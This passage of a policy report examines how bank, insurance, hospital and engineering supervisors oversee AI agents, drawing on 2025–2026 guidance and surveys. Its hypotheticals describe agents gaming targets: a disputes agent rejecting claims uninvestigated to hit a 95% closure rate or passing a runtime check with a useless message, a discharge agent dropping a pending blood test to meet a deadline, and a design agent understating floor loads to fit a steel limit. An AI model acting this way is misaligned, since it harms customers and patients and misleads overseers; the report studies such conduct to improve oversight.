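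By October, regulators' questions dealt more directly with agents. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that American regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

These are good questions about an agent that obviously goes wrong, but a kill switch would have done little for the customer with the missing sofa, because nobody knew to use it. The accounts are also secondhand and come from people who had reasons to talk to a reporter. They are decent evidence of what examiners ask, but not of how often a bank's answer was unsatisfactory.

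*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies released the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Most of those banks are small, and each also has a federal supervisor. A small bank is more likely to buy a finished agent than to build one, and it may have nobody on staff who could test it. The published questions could be especially helpful to such a bank, because it can ask its vendor the same questions before signing a contract.

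Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal examiners may inspect certain services that another company performs for a bank as though the bank performed them itself. They have long used this power to inspect companies that run banks' core software. It could arguably extend to model providers, although an examiner trained in payment systems would probably struggle to judge how a provider trains its models.

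### Singapore, Britain and the euro area

Singapore has gone further than the United States in writing guidance for agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management in October 2026 and is phasing them in during 2027 and 2028. MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence. But MAS can consider how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's overall risk, so ignoring them may count against the firm. Ignoring the OCC's framework does not by itself count against an American bank.

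The November 2025 consultation draft explicitly covered generative AI and agents. It proposed that firms list their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance resembles the OCC's transfer of agency. Complexity is close to technical sophistication, which the OCC sets aside. For the reason given above, MAS probably has the better approach for misaligned behaviour.

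In July 2026 MAS also published a paper on runtime safeguards, which are controls that act while an agent is working. In the disputes system, such a safeguard could stop the agent from closing a case as "insufficient evidence" unless the log contained a message to the shop and enough time had passed for a reply. This does not depend on anyone noticing a pattern months later. But it stops only the shortcuts that somebody anticipated, and an agent might learn to pass the check by sending the shop a useless message.

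British regulators rely mainly on rules that predate agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. A bank that tracked only the speed of its disputes team would have trouble meeting that standard. The Senior Managers Regime makes a named executive answerable for each main area of a bank's business. Since 2024, the Bank of England's supervisors have also applied model risk principles to banks that use their own models to calculate capital.

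In January 2026 the FCA opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, including through agents that act for customers. The same month, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must know about the systems they are responsible for. The criticism was fair, because managers cannot easily show that they took reasonable care over an agent if nobody has told them what that involves.

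The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In 2025 it added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The guide covers the models that banks use to calculate capital and would not normally cover a disputes agent. ECB supervisors have since concentrated on resilience. According to Anand and colleagues, they and Bank of England supervisors were pressing banks in October to improve their recovery plans because they feared that serious disruption in financial markets would come sooner than they had expected.

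### Insurance supervisors

An insurer's claims agent can fail in the same way as a bank's disputes agent. For example, an agent with a target for closing claims might reject a homeowner's claim for storm damage without asking for the surveyor's report.

American states regulate insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which takes effect in a state only when that state issues it. About half the states had done so by the end of 2025. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written program for governing its AI systems and should seek audit rights in its contracts with vendors where appropriate. Decisions that affect consumers must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory. The bulletin also lists what a regulator may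 request, including testing records and the vendor contracts.

The bulletin adds little new law, but existing insurance law is quite demanding on this point. Under the NAIC's model act on claims practices, which many states have adopted in some form, an insurer commits an unfair practice if it refuses to pay claims without a reasonable investigation and does so knowingly or often enough. A regulator who found the homeowner's case and several hundred like it could object on those grounds, without relying on any rule specific to AI.

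Examiners can find it hard to discover which AI systems an insurer uses, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) has developed an evaluation tool, which a dozen states set out to pilot during 2026. In the draft version, an insurer first reports how many AI systems it uses and for what. It then describes its governance, gives details of its high-risk systems and explains the data behind them. An examiner can stop after the first part if the insurer uses little AI. This design is risky because the insurer decides which systems count as high-risk, and it might omit an agent from the later parts on the grounds that the agent only assists with claims.

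Handling storm claims is not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. The opinion covers fairness, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with stricter measures for uses that could do more harm. It created no new duties, so a national supervisor who wanted to act against the storm-claims agent would have to rely on existing insurance law.

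### The argument over flexible guidance

Supervisors have a practical reason to avoid detailed rules. Sources told Reuters for a June report that formal guidance might soon be out of date because AI was advancing far faster than regulators could learn about it and write rules. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on existing risk-management frameworks, but added that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

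Banks generally like flexibility too, but they appear to want firm rules about who pays when an agent makes a mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues that clear rules have often helped financial innovation. It cites the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which gave customers the confidence to use electronic payments by setting basic protections and liability. The association thinks agents need similar clarity, because the law does not fully settle who is responsible when a customer's agent sends money to the wrong place. It is understandable that banks would want firm rules on liability and looser ones on prevention, but customers might prefer the reverse.

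State attorneys general and critics in the Senate have argued that examiners working from flexible guidance lack force. Several developments in 2026 support this argument. The OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for supervisory warnings and enforcement, which they said would focus examiners on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The disputes agent's first visible fault might well be procedural, such as a missing record of contact with the shop. Even $22 million a year in wrongly rejected claims would not threaten a very large bank's finances.

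The OCC may also have fewer staff to carry out inspections. In June it offered staff buyouts ahead of a new round of job cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026). A month earlier, it and the Fed had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems against the latest AI models, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The pause may have been the right decision, since the engineers who answer examiners' questions are often the ones who fix the weaknesses, but it also reduced outside scrutiny during those weeks.

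The worry that rules will become outdated is a good argument against rules that specify techniques, but a much weaker one against rules that specify what the customer is owed. A 2023 requirement to test chatbots with a particular set of prompts would be nearly useless today. The Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974 requires a card issuer to investigate a claim that goods never arrived before rejecting it, and although Congress wrote that rule for clerks with paper files, it still applies to the sofa case. An American examiner who found the uninvestigated claims could therefore cite a breach of law, whatever the status of the guidance on agents. At banks with more than $10 billion in assets, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has the main responsibility for examining compliance with that law, so the OCC's examiners and their new framework might not be involved.

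The best argument for specific guidance on agents is that it helps somebody find breaches. An opinion article in American Banker suggests asking whether a bank can name the person, rather than a committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. That question should remain useful over time. A rule requiring an answer would be short, and banks could comply whatever model they used.

### Whether supervisors ask for tests of misaligned behaviour

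SR 11-7 and its replacement do not call for tests of misaligned behaviour. The NAIC's bulletin and EIOPA's opinion do not either, and concentrate on accuracy, security, fairness and the governance around them. A bank could satisfy a request for accuracy tests by running the disputes agent on 5,000 old cases with no deadline. It would learn how often the agent misreads a receipt, but not what the agent does when investigating a case would make a 95% target harder to meet.

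The OCC's framework has components for testing, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity, but none has misaligned behaviour in its title. Under the component on permitted use, an examiner could ask how the bank knows that the agent stays within its purpose when the work is hard, and that question could lead to a test for misaligned behaviour. The OCC leaves it to examiners to decide whether to ask. The framework sets no expectations, so the bank could decline to run the test without being in breach.

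The Financial Stability Board's June draft comes closest to an explicit request. It suggested that staff try repeatedly to force an agent into forbidden actions. That would probably catch an agent that can be talked into an unauthorized refund. It might miss the agent that closes difficult cases early, because the bank allows it to close cases and nobody has to force it to. A better test would give the agent hard disputes and a tight target, then check what it did before each decision. Supervisors could ask for this without settling any question about what happens inside the model.

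### What confidential supervision lets outsiders learn

American examination reports and ratings are confidential. The OCC treats them as its own property even when they are in the bank's files, and the bank generally may not disclose them without permission. Freedom of information law exempts them, and regulators can often resist handing them over in lawsuits. Formal enforcement orders are usually public, but most examinations end without one.

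Supervisors have good reasons to keep inspection findings confidential. Bank staff are more likely to admit a weakness if it will not appear in a newspaper, news of a serious problem could start a run on deposits, and some findings would help criminals. In July 2026 the federal banking agencies agreed on extra protection for "highly sensitive" material, including network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which staff or contractors try to break into the bank's own systems. Bank management identifies the material, and the agencies then decide whether to apply the extra measures, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026). One measure, described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), is to review documents at the bank without copying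 them to the agencies' systems.

A bank might reasonably ask for the same treatment for its prompt injection tests, since a list of messages that fool the disputes agent would help a dishonest shop. But if examiners leave these results at each bank, they may find it harder to notice that six banks have the same weakness.

Secrecy can also hide a long list of known problems. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned the number only because the Fed published a review of its own supervision after the failure. Customers whose claims are wrongly rejected by a bank's AI disputes agent are unlikely to get such a review, because these errors rarely cause a bank to fail.

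Outsiders can read the OCC's framework and the state examiners' questions, so they know roughly what an examiner may ask, but they do not see the answers. Supervisors can share more without identifying individual banks. MAS did so in December 2024, when it published findings from its review of how a group of banks managed the risks of AI models, including practices it considered good. A similar paper on agents could warn other banks about closure targets like the 95% one and describe how an examiner found the uninvestigated claims.

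## How hospitals and engineering firms are held to account

Hospitals and engineering firms have no standing supervisor like the OCC. A hospital's agent may have to comply with medical device law, and the hospital usually answers to an accreditor, a private body that inspects hospitals against its own standards. Accountability in engineering depends mainly on licensed engineers, who put their seals on drawings and can lose their licences over bad ones.

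Suppose an American hospital builds an agent on a licensed model to prepare discharge papers. The agent reads the patient's record, summarizes the stay, lists the medicines and suggests follow-up appointments, and a doctor signs the result. The hospital needs to free up beds, so it instructs the agent to have the papers ready by noon. One patient's blood test is still at the laboratory. The agent might leave the test out because it misread the entry, which is an ordinary failure, or because an unfinished item would delay the papers, which is misaligned behaviour. Either way, the doctor sees the same page, and the patient goes home unaware that a result is due.

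### When hospital software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In 2016 Congress excluded certain software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- it does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace;
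- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline;
- it supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Small differences in the data that software uses can change whether the FDA regulates it as a device. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings can stay outside the FDA's oversight, but not if it also measures something in the image. Many licensed models accept images, so the hospital's engineers could turn their agent into a device by letting it open the scans as well as the reports.

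Whether the FDA oversees software also depends on how soon the predicted event could happen. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history and blood pressure can avoid oversight, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A clinician may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared, and both are more likely when there is no time to consider anything else.

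The discharge agent as described probably isn't a medical device. The FDA's examples of software that falls outside the device definition include a program that gathers care instructions and medication needs to help a clinician assemble discharge papers. That would change if the agent ordered the follow-up test itself, because it would no longer be recommending anything to a professional. It would also change if the agent advised patients directly. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, although it does not enforce its requirements against every low-risk product.

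The FDA recommends that software alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data. In the blood test case, such a notice would have given the doctor a reason to look again. But an agent that has left out the test to finish on time may leave out the notice too, so it would be safer to have ordinary software compare the papers with the laboratory's list of pending tests. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth condition in other ways.

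### When the hospital builds the tool for itself

Device law places most duties on manufacturers, and it is unclear whether a hospital becomes one by building software for its own wards. A federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* excuses licensed practitioners from registering if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of a doctor who creates an app that records patients' heart rhythms. The doctor and colleagues in the same group practice can give the app to patients without having to register or apply for approval. The exemption ends if the doctor promotes the app to other physicians generally. The passage does not mention hospitals.

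*FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, a 2023 analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green in Health Law Advisor, concludes that hospitals should not count on the exemption. It distinguishes a doctor who writes software for her own patients from a hospital that hires engineers to write it with doctors' advice. State medical boards can discipline the doctor but cannot review the engineers' code, and the FDA dislikes leaving a risk that no regulator covers. The firm also cites earlier cases in which the FDA asserted authority over healthcare providers, such as hospitals that cleaned and reused single-use devices.

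One of those precedents has since weakened. The FDA had long maintained that it could regulate tests that a laboratory designs and uses itself, but in March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down its rule on them, and the agency withdrew the rule later that year. A hospital could now argue that its discharge agent, like those tests, is part of a medical service, though the court did not rule on software.

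Even if the FDA has the authority, it may seldom use it. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, says the agency is not staffed to inspect hospital IT departments (*Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in “FDA Regulation of AI Complicated”*). Another federal rule requires developers of certified health record systems to disclose the purpose, logic and data inputs of the AI tools they supply, but the rule does not apply to tools a hospital develops itself (HIT Consultant, 2025). A hospital could therefore build its own discharge agent and use it for years without any federal official reading a description of it.

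### The European and British rules

An explicit European Union rule lets a hospital make and use its own medical software without the conformity assessment that a commercial manufacturer needs. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* lists the main conditions. The hospital must have safety standards and quality management in place, must not produce the device on an industrial scale, and must have patients whose needs no equivalent product on the market can meet. The exemption also covers modifying or combining existing systems, so it could plausibly apply to an agent built around a licensed model, if the agent counts as a medical device.

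Before 2021 the EU did not regulate in-house devices. The current regulation requires an "appropriate" quality management system but does not specify what that is, according to *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software*. Two hospitals could therefore test the same agent to quite different standards and both comply.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening these conditions so that hospitals could pass their devices to other hospitals in the interest of patients' health, and could keep using a device for ten years after an equivalent commercial product appeared. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the help for hospital developers but think the conditions would do little to restrain software, because every medical device is meant to serve patients' health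 and a developer can always add a feature so that no product on the market is quite equivalent. They also warn that a company could reach patients without a conformity assessment of its own by supplying software to a hospital, which would put it into service under the hospital's quality system. One author works for Philips, which sells medical devices and would have to compete with such software, but the argument still seems sound.

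The EU AI Act may not cover software that hospitals build themselves. Freyer and colleagues explain that the Act's high-risk duties apply to medical software that must be reviewed by a notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices. Hospital-built software is exempt from this review, so it would arguably be exempt from the high-risk duties too, even after they take effect in August 2028. The EU's medical device regulation requires hospitals to publish a declaration about each device they build, but a draft report in the European Parliament proposes dropping that requirement. Losing the declaration would matter more than the paperwork saved, because it may be the only way for patients to learn that the software exists.

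England's National Health Service (NHS) relies more on a named clinician. Its clinical safety standards require a Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a trained and registered clinician, to oversee a log of hazards and a written argument that the system is safe enough to use. One standard applies to whoever makes health software and another to the organization that deploys it. A hospital that builds its own discharge agent has to meet both, and somebody would have to consider in writing what happens if the agent omits a pending test.

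### What the Joint Commission asks of hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes technology companies. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers clinical and administrative tools that hospitals build or buy. It therefore covers the discharge agent, whether or not the agent is a medical device.

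Under the guidance, a hospital should have a formal structure for overseeing AI, led by someone with technical expertise, and should keep its board informed. Before using a tool, the hospital should find out how the developer tested it and whether those tests covered patients like its own, and should check the tool on local data. Once the tool is in use, the hospital should keep testing the tool's performance, compare the tool's outputs with known values, and watch for updates that call for an unplanned check. The guidance also encourages confidential reporting of safety events.

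Much of this assumes that someone outside the hospital made the tool. A hospital that builds its own agent has to ask its own engineers the questions about testing. The model provider can answer some of them, but it doesn't know the conditions in which the hospital uses the agent, such as the noon deadline.

The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest checking a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about care, with frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and only periodic ones for those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks." This is sensible in general, but it could mislead a hospital about discharge papers, which are documentation even though a blood test missing from them could endanger a patient. The bank's disputes agent could similarly end up in too low a risk tier.

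*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) noted in January that the Joint Commission had not added the guidance to its accreditation requirements. The paper describes accreditation as a precondition for billing insurers, although a hospital can also qualify for Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, through a state inspection. If the Joint Commission required local testing, hospitals would have a strong financial reason to do it.

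In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, but does not certify individual tools, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. Hospitals can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*.

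Two of the commission's executives told Healthcare Dive that they had avoided being too prescriptive. They considered specifying who should sit on a hospital's AI committee but decided against it because at a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler. Applicants do need some kind of registry of their AI products and a way to track changes to them. Each hospital decides which tools need review. William Walders, the commission's chief digital officer, would leave out a washing machine and include a CT scanner. It is harder to decide whether a discharge agent needs review.

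In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey network, became the first health system to earn the certification. Its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) reports that the commission reviewed how the network manages safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the network has a working process for its AI tools, but it does not show patients that any particular agent passed a test.

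The guidance could still matter in court. Judges hold doctors and hospitals to a standard of reasonable care, and Palmieri and colleagues expect guidance from respected organizations to influence what counts as reasonable. A doctor sued over the missing blood test could cite the guidance to argue that the hospital should have tested the agent. Small hospitals may struggle to meet that standard. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many could not run an independent audit for bias. Only 44% of hospitals using AI had checked it for bias on their own data.

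Palmieri and colleagues also question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. State agencies license doctors, so hospitals do not examine every doctor's competence from scratch, but no agency does the equivalent for AI. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Biden administration favoured the idea, and the Trump administration opposes it, partly out of concern that large vendors would entrench themselves. Shared testing would save much effort on a product that many hospitals buy, but it would help less with an agent that one hospital has assembled from its own instructions, records and deadlines.

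### One hospital's review from proposal to monitoring

Duke Health in North Carolina has one of the better-documented review processes. Bedoya and colleagues (2022) described it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. They wrote about software that predicts events such as a patient's deterioration, not about agents, but the steps carry over fairly well:

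1. The team that wants to use a tool registers it with an oversight committee and explains its purpose.
2. The committee judges how risky the tool is and how much review it needs.
3. The developers show how the tool performs on past records.
4. The tool runs silently on live data. Staff do not see its output, so mistakes cannot affect patients.
5. A limited group of clinicians uses the tool, and the reviewers measure whether it helps.
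6. The hospital releases the tool more widely, monitors it and reviews it again periodically.

The silent stage would be the best chance to catch the missing blood test. Reviewers could compare each morning's drafts with the laboratory's list of pending results, and they would soon notice if omissions became more common as noon approached. During the limited release, the hospital could check whether doctors spot an omission before signing by removing a pending test from a few drafts, provided somebody corrected the papers before the patient left.

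The last step would be harder with an agent, because an agent can change at any time, while a prediction model usually stays the same until somebody retrains it. Unless the committee decides which changes require an agent to repeat the silent stage, the agent in use could soon differ from the one it approved.

By 2022 Duke was managing 52 models in this way. Stanford Health Care, which has published a similar process, also estimates beforehand whether staff will have the capacity to act on a tool's output. Of the first six tools it reported assessing, two had moved on to planning and implementation. Both hospitals were describing their own work, and both belong to universities with many data scientists, so their accounts are weak evidence of ordinary hospital practice, though they are good evidence of what a careful hospital can do.

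### Responsible charge in engineering

American states license professional engineers, and for most buildings and bridges a licensed engineer must seal the drawings. The seal means the engineer was in responsible charge, usually defined as direct control and personal supervision of the work. If a beam fails, the engineer cannot blame the junior colleague or the software that sized it. Many states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, so the rule does not cover most cars or household appliances.

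The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) interprets responsible charge to mean that the engineer must be involved from conception to completion and must make the engineering decisions or direct the people who do. An engineer who only reviews finished drawings does not meet this standard.

Suppose a firm builds an agent that reads an architect's plans, calculates the loads on each floor, chooses the steel beams and drafts the drawings. The agent chooses 400 beams in an afternoon. An engineer who needs 20 minutes to recheck each one would take 133 hours, more than three working weeks, and the firm would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

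Responsible charge has not traditionally required engineers to recheck every beam. For decades they have used structural analysis programs without repeating the arithmetic by hand. The engineer chooses the loads and the model of the structure, and the program applies the same equations every time. But an agent may also choose the loads, which is the kind of engineering decision that the NSPE reserves for the engineer.

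The choice of load can matter more than any later step in the calculation. American codes commonly require an office floor to support 50 pounds per square foot of people and furniture, and a light storage floor to support 125. For a simply supported beam carrying an evenly distributed load, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per foot and L is the span. With beams 30 feet long and 10 feet apart, the office load produces a moment of about 56,000 foot-pounds and the storage load about 141,000.

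If the agent mistakes a storage room for an office, that is an ordinary failure. The behaviour is misaligned if the agent's instructions limit the total weight of steel and it treats the storage room as an office to keep the beams under that limit. This resembles the case of the bank's 95% target. A second engineer who repeated the calculation would find nothing wrong with it. Someone would have to compare the assumed load with the architect's plan to find the error.

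The engineer can probably stay in responsible charge if the agent has to stop for review at the right points. It could first list the load it proposes for each room, and the engineer could check a few dozen rooms against the plans in an hour or two. A conventional program could then do the arithmetic, and the engineer could recheck by hand the most heavily loaded beams and a random sample of the rest. If the agent runs from the plans to the finished drawings without stopping, the engineer is reviewing work that somebody else, or nobody, directed. A seal on those drawings probably would not satisfy the NSPE.

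### What engineering bodies and firms have published

The NSPE's ethics board considered a similar problem in a case from its 2024 series. An engineer used AI-assisted software to draft design documents, gave them a cursory review and sealed them. The client then found wrong dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that using the software was not unethical in itself but that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge. It also found that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

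That last conclusion seems too generous to the engineer. A client who knew that an agent had chosen the loads might well pay for an independent check. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose members value and survey property, has had a binding standard on disclosure since March 2026. Members must tell clients in writing before using AI for work that materially affects the service, and must record whether they judge its output to be reliable.

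The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 that AI cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. The policy does not specify how much of the AI's work the engineer must check, such as how many beams in a design that has 400. A licensing board could give more useful guidance by stating which decisions an engineer must make personally and what records would prove that the engineer made them.

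Engineering firms have business reasons to publicize what their software can do. AECOM, one of the largest American firms, announced in November 2025 that it was buying Consigli, a Norwegian company whose software automates parts of building design. The purchase shows that a major firm wants to own such tools rather than just license them. Investors would be interested in how much time the software saves. A building's owner would want to know who approves the loads, but no general rule requires an engineering firm to publish its internal checks, so the owner may have to ask for them in the contract.

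### Who tests, who inspects and what the public can see

| System | Who must test it before use | Who may inspect | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital's agent that is a regulated device | The manufacturer, which may be the hospital | The FDA | The FDA's decision to allow it on the market |
| American hospital's agent that is not a device | No specific federal duty; the Joint Commission recommends local testing | The accreditor and state health inspectors, as part of wider inspections | The hospital's accreditation, and its AI certification if it has one |
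| EU hospital's in-house device | The hospital, under its own quality system | National device authorities | A declaration about the device, for now |
| American engineering firm's agent | The engineer in responsible charge decides what checks the work needs | Building officials review the plans; a licensing board can investigate a complaint | Often the permit drawings, and disciplinary decisions |

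Engineers may have the loosest duty to test their agents, but outsiders can check their product more easily than a hospital's. Widely used building codes require drawings to state the floor loads that the engineer assumed. Even without knowing that the firm used an agent, an official reviewing the plans could notice that 50 pounds per square foot is too low for a room labelled "storage". A reader of discharge papers, by contrast, would need the laboratory's records to discover that a blood test is missing. The hospital has those records, but the patient may not think to request them.

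## What companies report in surveys

Supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential, but they sometimes send many firms the same questionnaire and publish the totals. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a recent example, the fourth in a survey series it runs with the FCA. Taking part was voluntary. In a law firm's note to clients, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Berchem (2026) urged all firms to complete the online form by 31 July.

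According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, and 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about agents. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so the two regulators describe the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

Of the 105 firms that completed the detailed questions, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The share among all 196 respondents could be anywhere from about 43%, if none of the other 91 had agents, to 89%, if all of them did. The share among all British financial firms could fall outside that range, because some firms did not respond to the survey.

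AI use has clearly spread since the previous edition, though the regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the questions make comparison difficult. In 2026, 86% of respondents used AI, up from 75% in 2024. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models accounted for 17% of all uses. Two years later, generative AI accounted for 56% of systems. The two categories are not identical, but the difference in wording probably doesn't fully explain such a large rise.

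### How much freedom firms say they give their agents

The survey results divide agents into four kinds by how freely they act. The shares add up to 150%, so firms could evidently choose more than one kind. The last column applies the categories to the hypothetical bank's disputes agent.

| Kind of agent | Share of the 105 firms | Does the disputes agent fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports human decisions | 80% | Not really, because it decides most disputes itself |
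| Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | Yes, if the bank's written instructions count as rules |
| Has "conditional autonomy", with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Yes, because staff approve refunds above £1,000 |
| Has broad autonomy, starting and carrying out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | Arguably, because nobody reviews its rejections |

The bank could honestly put its agent in any of the last three rows, but an employee filling in a form for the bank's regulators would probably not pick the last one. The 2% figure represents two of 105 firms, so it would have more than doubled if three more had described a similar agent as broadly autonomous.

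The 80% could be too high because it includes firms whose agents only support human decisions. Some of that software would not count as an agent under the stricter definition from Kaptein and colleagues.

The word "autonomy" is as ambiguous as "agent". CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the financial firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Both figures could be right if the alliance counted agents that act within set rules, but it would be unwise to quote either without its definition of autonomy.

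British firms most often used agents for office productivity and coding. 16% used them for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within the next year. No more than 9% used or planned to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, so the disputes agent would be unusual in Britain for now. However, these percentages of firms don't show how many decisions agents make. At 10,000 disputes a day, a single bank's agent would decide more than 3.6 million cases a year.

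### Systems that come from suppliers

*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a survey in which firms rated how material each AI system is, which roughly means how much depends on it. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems rated highly material, up from 35% in 2024.

This is a share of systems, not of firms. Firms rated only about 7% of their systems as highly material, so highly material systems from third parties made up less than 4% of all systems. In 2024, firms had rated 16% of their systems as highly material. The share fell even though the number of such systems rose, presumably because firms have added many minor tools.

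A few institutions also dominate the totals. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43% of them, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. Third parties supplied 39% of all systems. If those ten firms bought only 25% of theirs, the third-party share among the other firms would be about 50%. A small insurer that compared itself with the published average would partly be comparing itself with the largest users of AI in the country.

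Firms report knowing far less about the systems they buy than about those they develop themselves. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems developed internally. Wraight writes that 81% relied "instead" on suppliers' assurances and contracts, but if the 24% and 81% have the same base, the two groups must overlap slightly, because the figures add up to more than 100%.

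It is unclear which side of this comparison the disputes agent belongs on. The bank's engineers wrote its instructions and connected its tools, so the bank could call it internally developed and claim deep knowledge of it. But the bank cannot inspect the licensed model. A bank could honestly be among the 77% without knowing whether its agent cuts corners when given a target that is hard to meet.

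Applying model risk management to vendors' models was a problem for 54% of respondents, and 34% called limited transparency a major constraint on using third-party AI. The British Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which allows regulators to oversee the resilience of the services they provide to the financial sector. That oversight should help if a cloud service fails, but it would not help much if the service was working and the model closed disputes without investigating them.

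### When a policy counts as oversight

Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. At least four in ten therefore had at least one of these documents but did not report ongoing monitoring.

Even the firms that reported both may not be checking much. Suppose our hypothetical bank has a 12-page policy that requires staff to monitor AI "in proportion to risk". A compliance officer receives a simple questionnaire, invented here, and answers it truthfully:

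- Does the firm have an AI policy? Yes, and the board approved it.
- Does a person oversee the agent's decisions? Yes, staff approve every refund above £1,000.
- Does the firm monitor the agent? Yes, managers have a screen that shows it closing 96% of cases within a day.
- Does the firm review the agent periodically? Yes, every March.

If 200 of the day's 10,000 disputes lead to refunds above £1,000, staff see 2% of the cases and none of the rejections. The managers' screen misleads anyone looking for uninvestigated claims, because its number goes up every time the agent rejects a claim without writing to the shop. The March review might uncover the problem if the reviewer reads rejected claims, but would miss it if they only check that the paperwork is current.

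The officer hasn't lied, and may never have heard of the 95% target. But anyone adding up the replies would record this bank as having a policy, human oversight, monitoring and regular review.

It would be better to ask companies for numbers, such as how many of the claims rejected by the agent last month they reinvestigated, and how many of those turned out to be valid. A bank that had not reinvestigated any would have to answer zero. Such questions take more work to answer, and a voluntary survey that asked many of them might get fewer than 105 full replies.

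### The Cambridge survey

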